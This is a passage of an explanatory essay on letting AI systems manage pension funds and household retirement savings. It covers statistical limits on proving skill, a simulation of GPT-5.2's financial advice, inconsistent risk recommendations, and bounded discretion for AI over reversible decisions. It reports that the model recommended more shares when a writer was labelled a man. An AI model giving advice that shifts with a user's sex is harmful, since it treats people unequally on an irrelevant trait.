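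Neither the trustees nor an AI can show that they are good at improving on a simple rule, such as keeping 60% of the fund in shares. Suppose an adviser's mix earns an average of one percentage point a year more than the rule's mix, and the yearly difference has a standard deviation of five points. The adviser's lead would take about 100 years to reach twice its standard error. The fund should therefore allow only small departures from the rule. For example, the AI might be free to keep between 55% and 65% in shares. If it chose 65% and shares then fell by 40% while everything else held its value, the extra five points would cost the fund 2% of its assets.

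### A household's pension choice

A household should choose its own aims and let an AI handle most of the routine work. For many people, the realistic alternative is no adviser at all. Choukhmane and colleagues asked 1,000 US adults to write their own requests for financial advice, then simulated a lifetime of following GPT-5.2's answers. In the simulation, almost everyone saved more than $10,000 by age 30 and invested in diversified share funds, which is better than many of the respondents were doing.

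The advice also had consistent faults. The model recommended spending too little in retirement and cutting spending too sharply after a job loss, even for people with enough savings. It also let the mix of investments drift as prices changed, which a separate program with a fixed rule could correct. It recommended more shares when the researchers labeled the writer as a man, so people should leave out their sex when it is irrelevant to the question.

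A household's aims are hard to measure. *Same Person, Different Advice* (2026) examined households that had answered the same question about risk more than once. When a household's answer changed, the share of savings the AI recommended holding in stocks moved by 24 to 35 percentage points, depending on the model. If stocks earn four percentage points a year more than bonds, a 30-point difference in that share would change the value of existing savings by roughly 40% over 30 years. An adviser should ask about risk several times and in concrete terms, such as whether the person would sell after losing $20,000.

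An AI can safely raise contributions or rebalance investments within limits that the household has set, because the household can change these decisions later. It should not be able to use the savings to buy an annuity, an income for life that usually can't be cancelled. Before buying one, the household should get a second opinion from an adviser who earns nothing from the sale.
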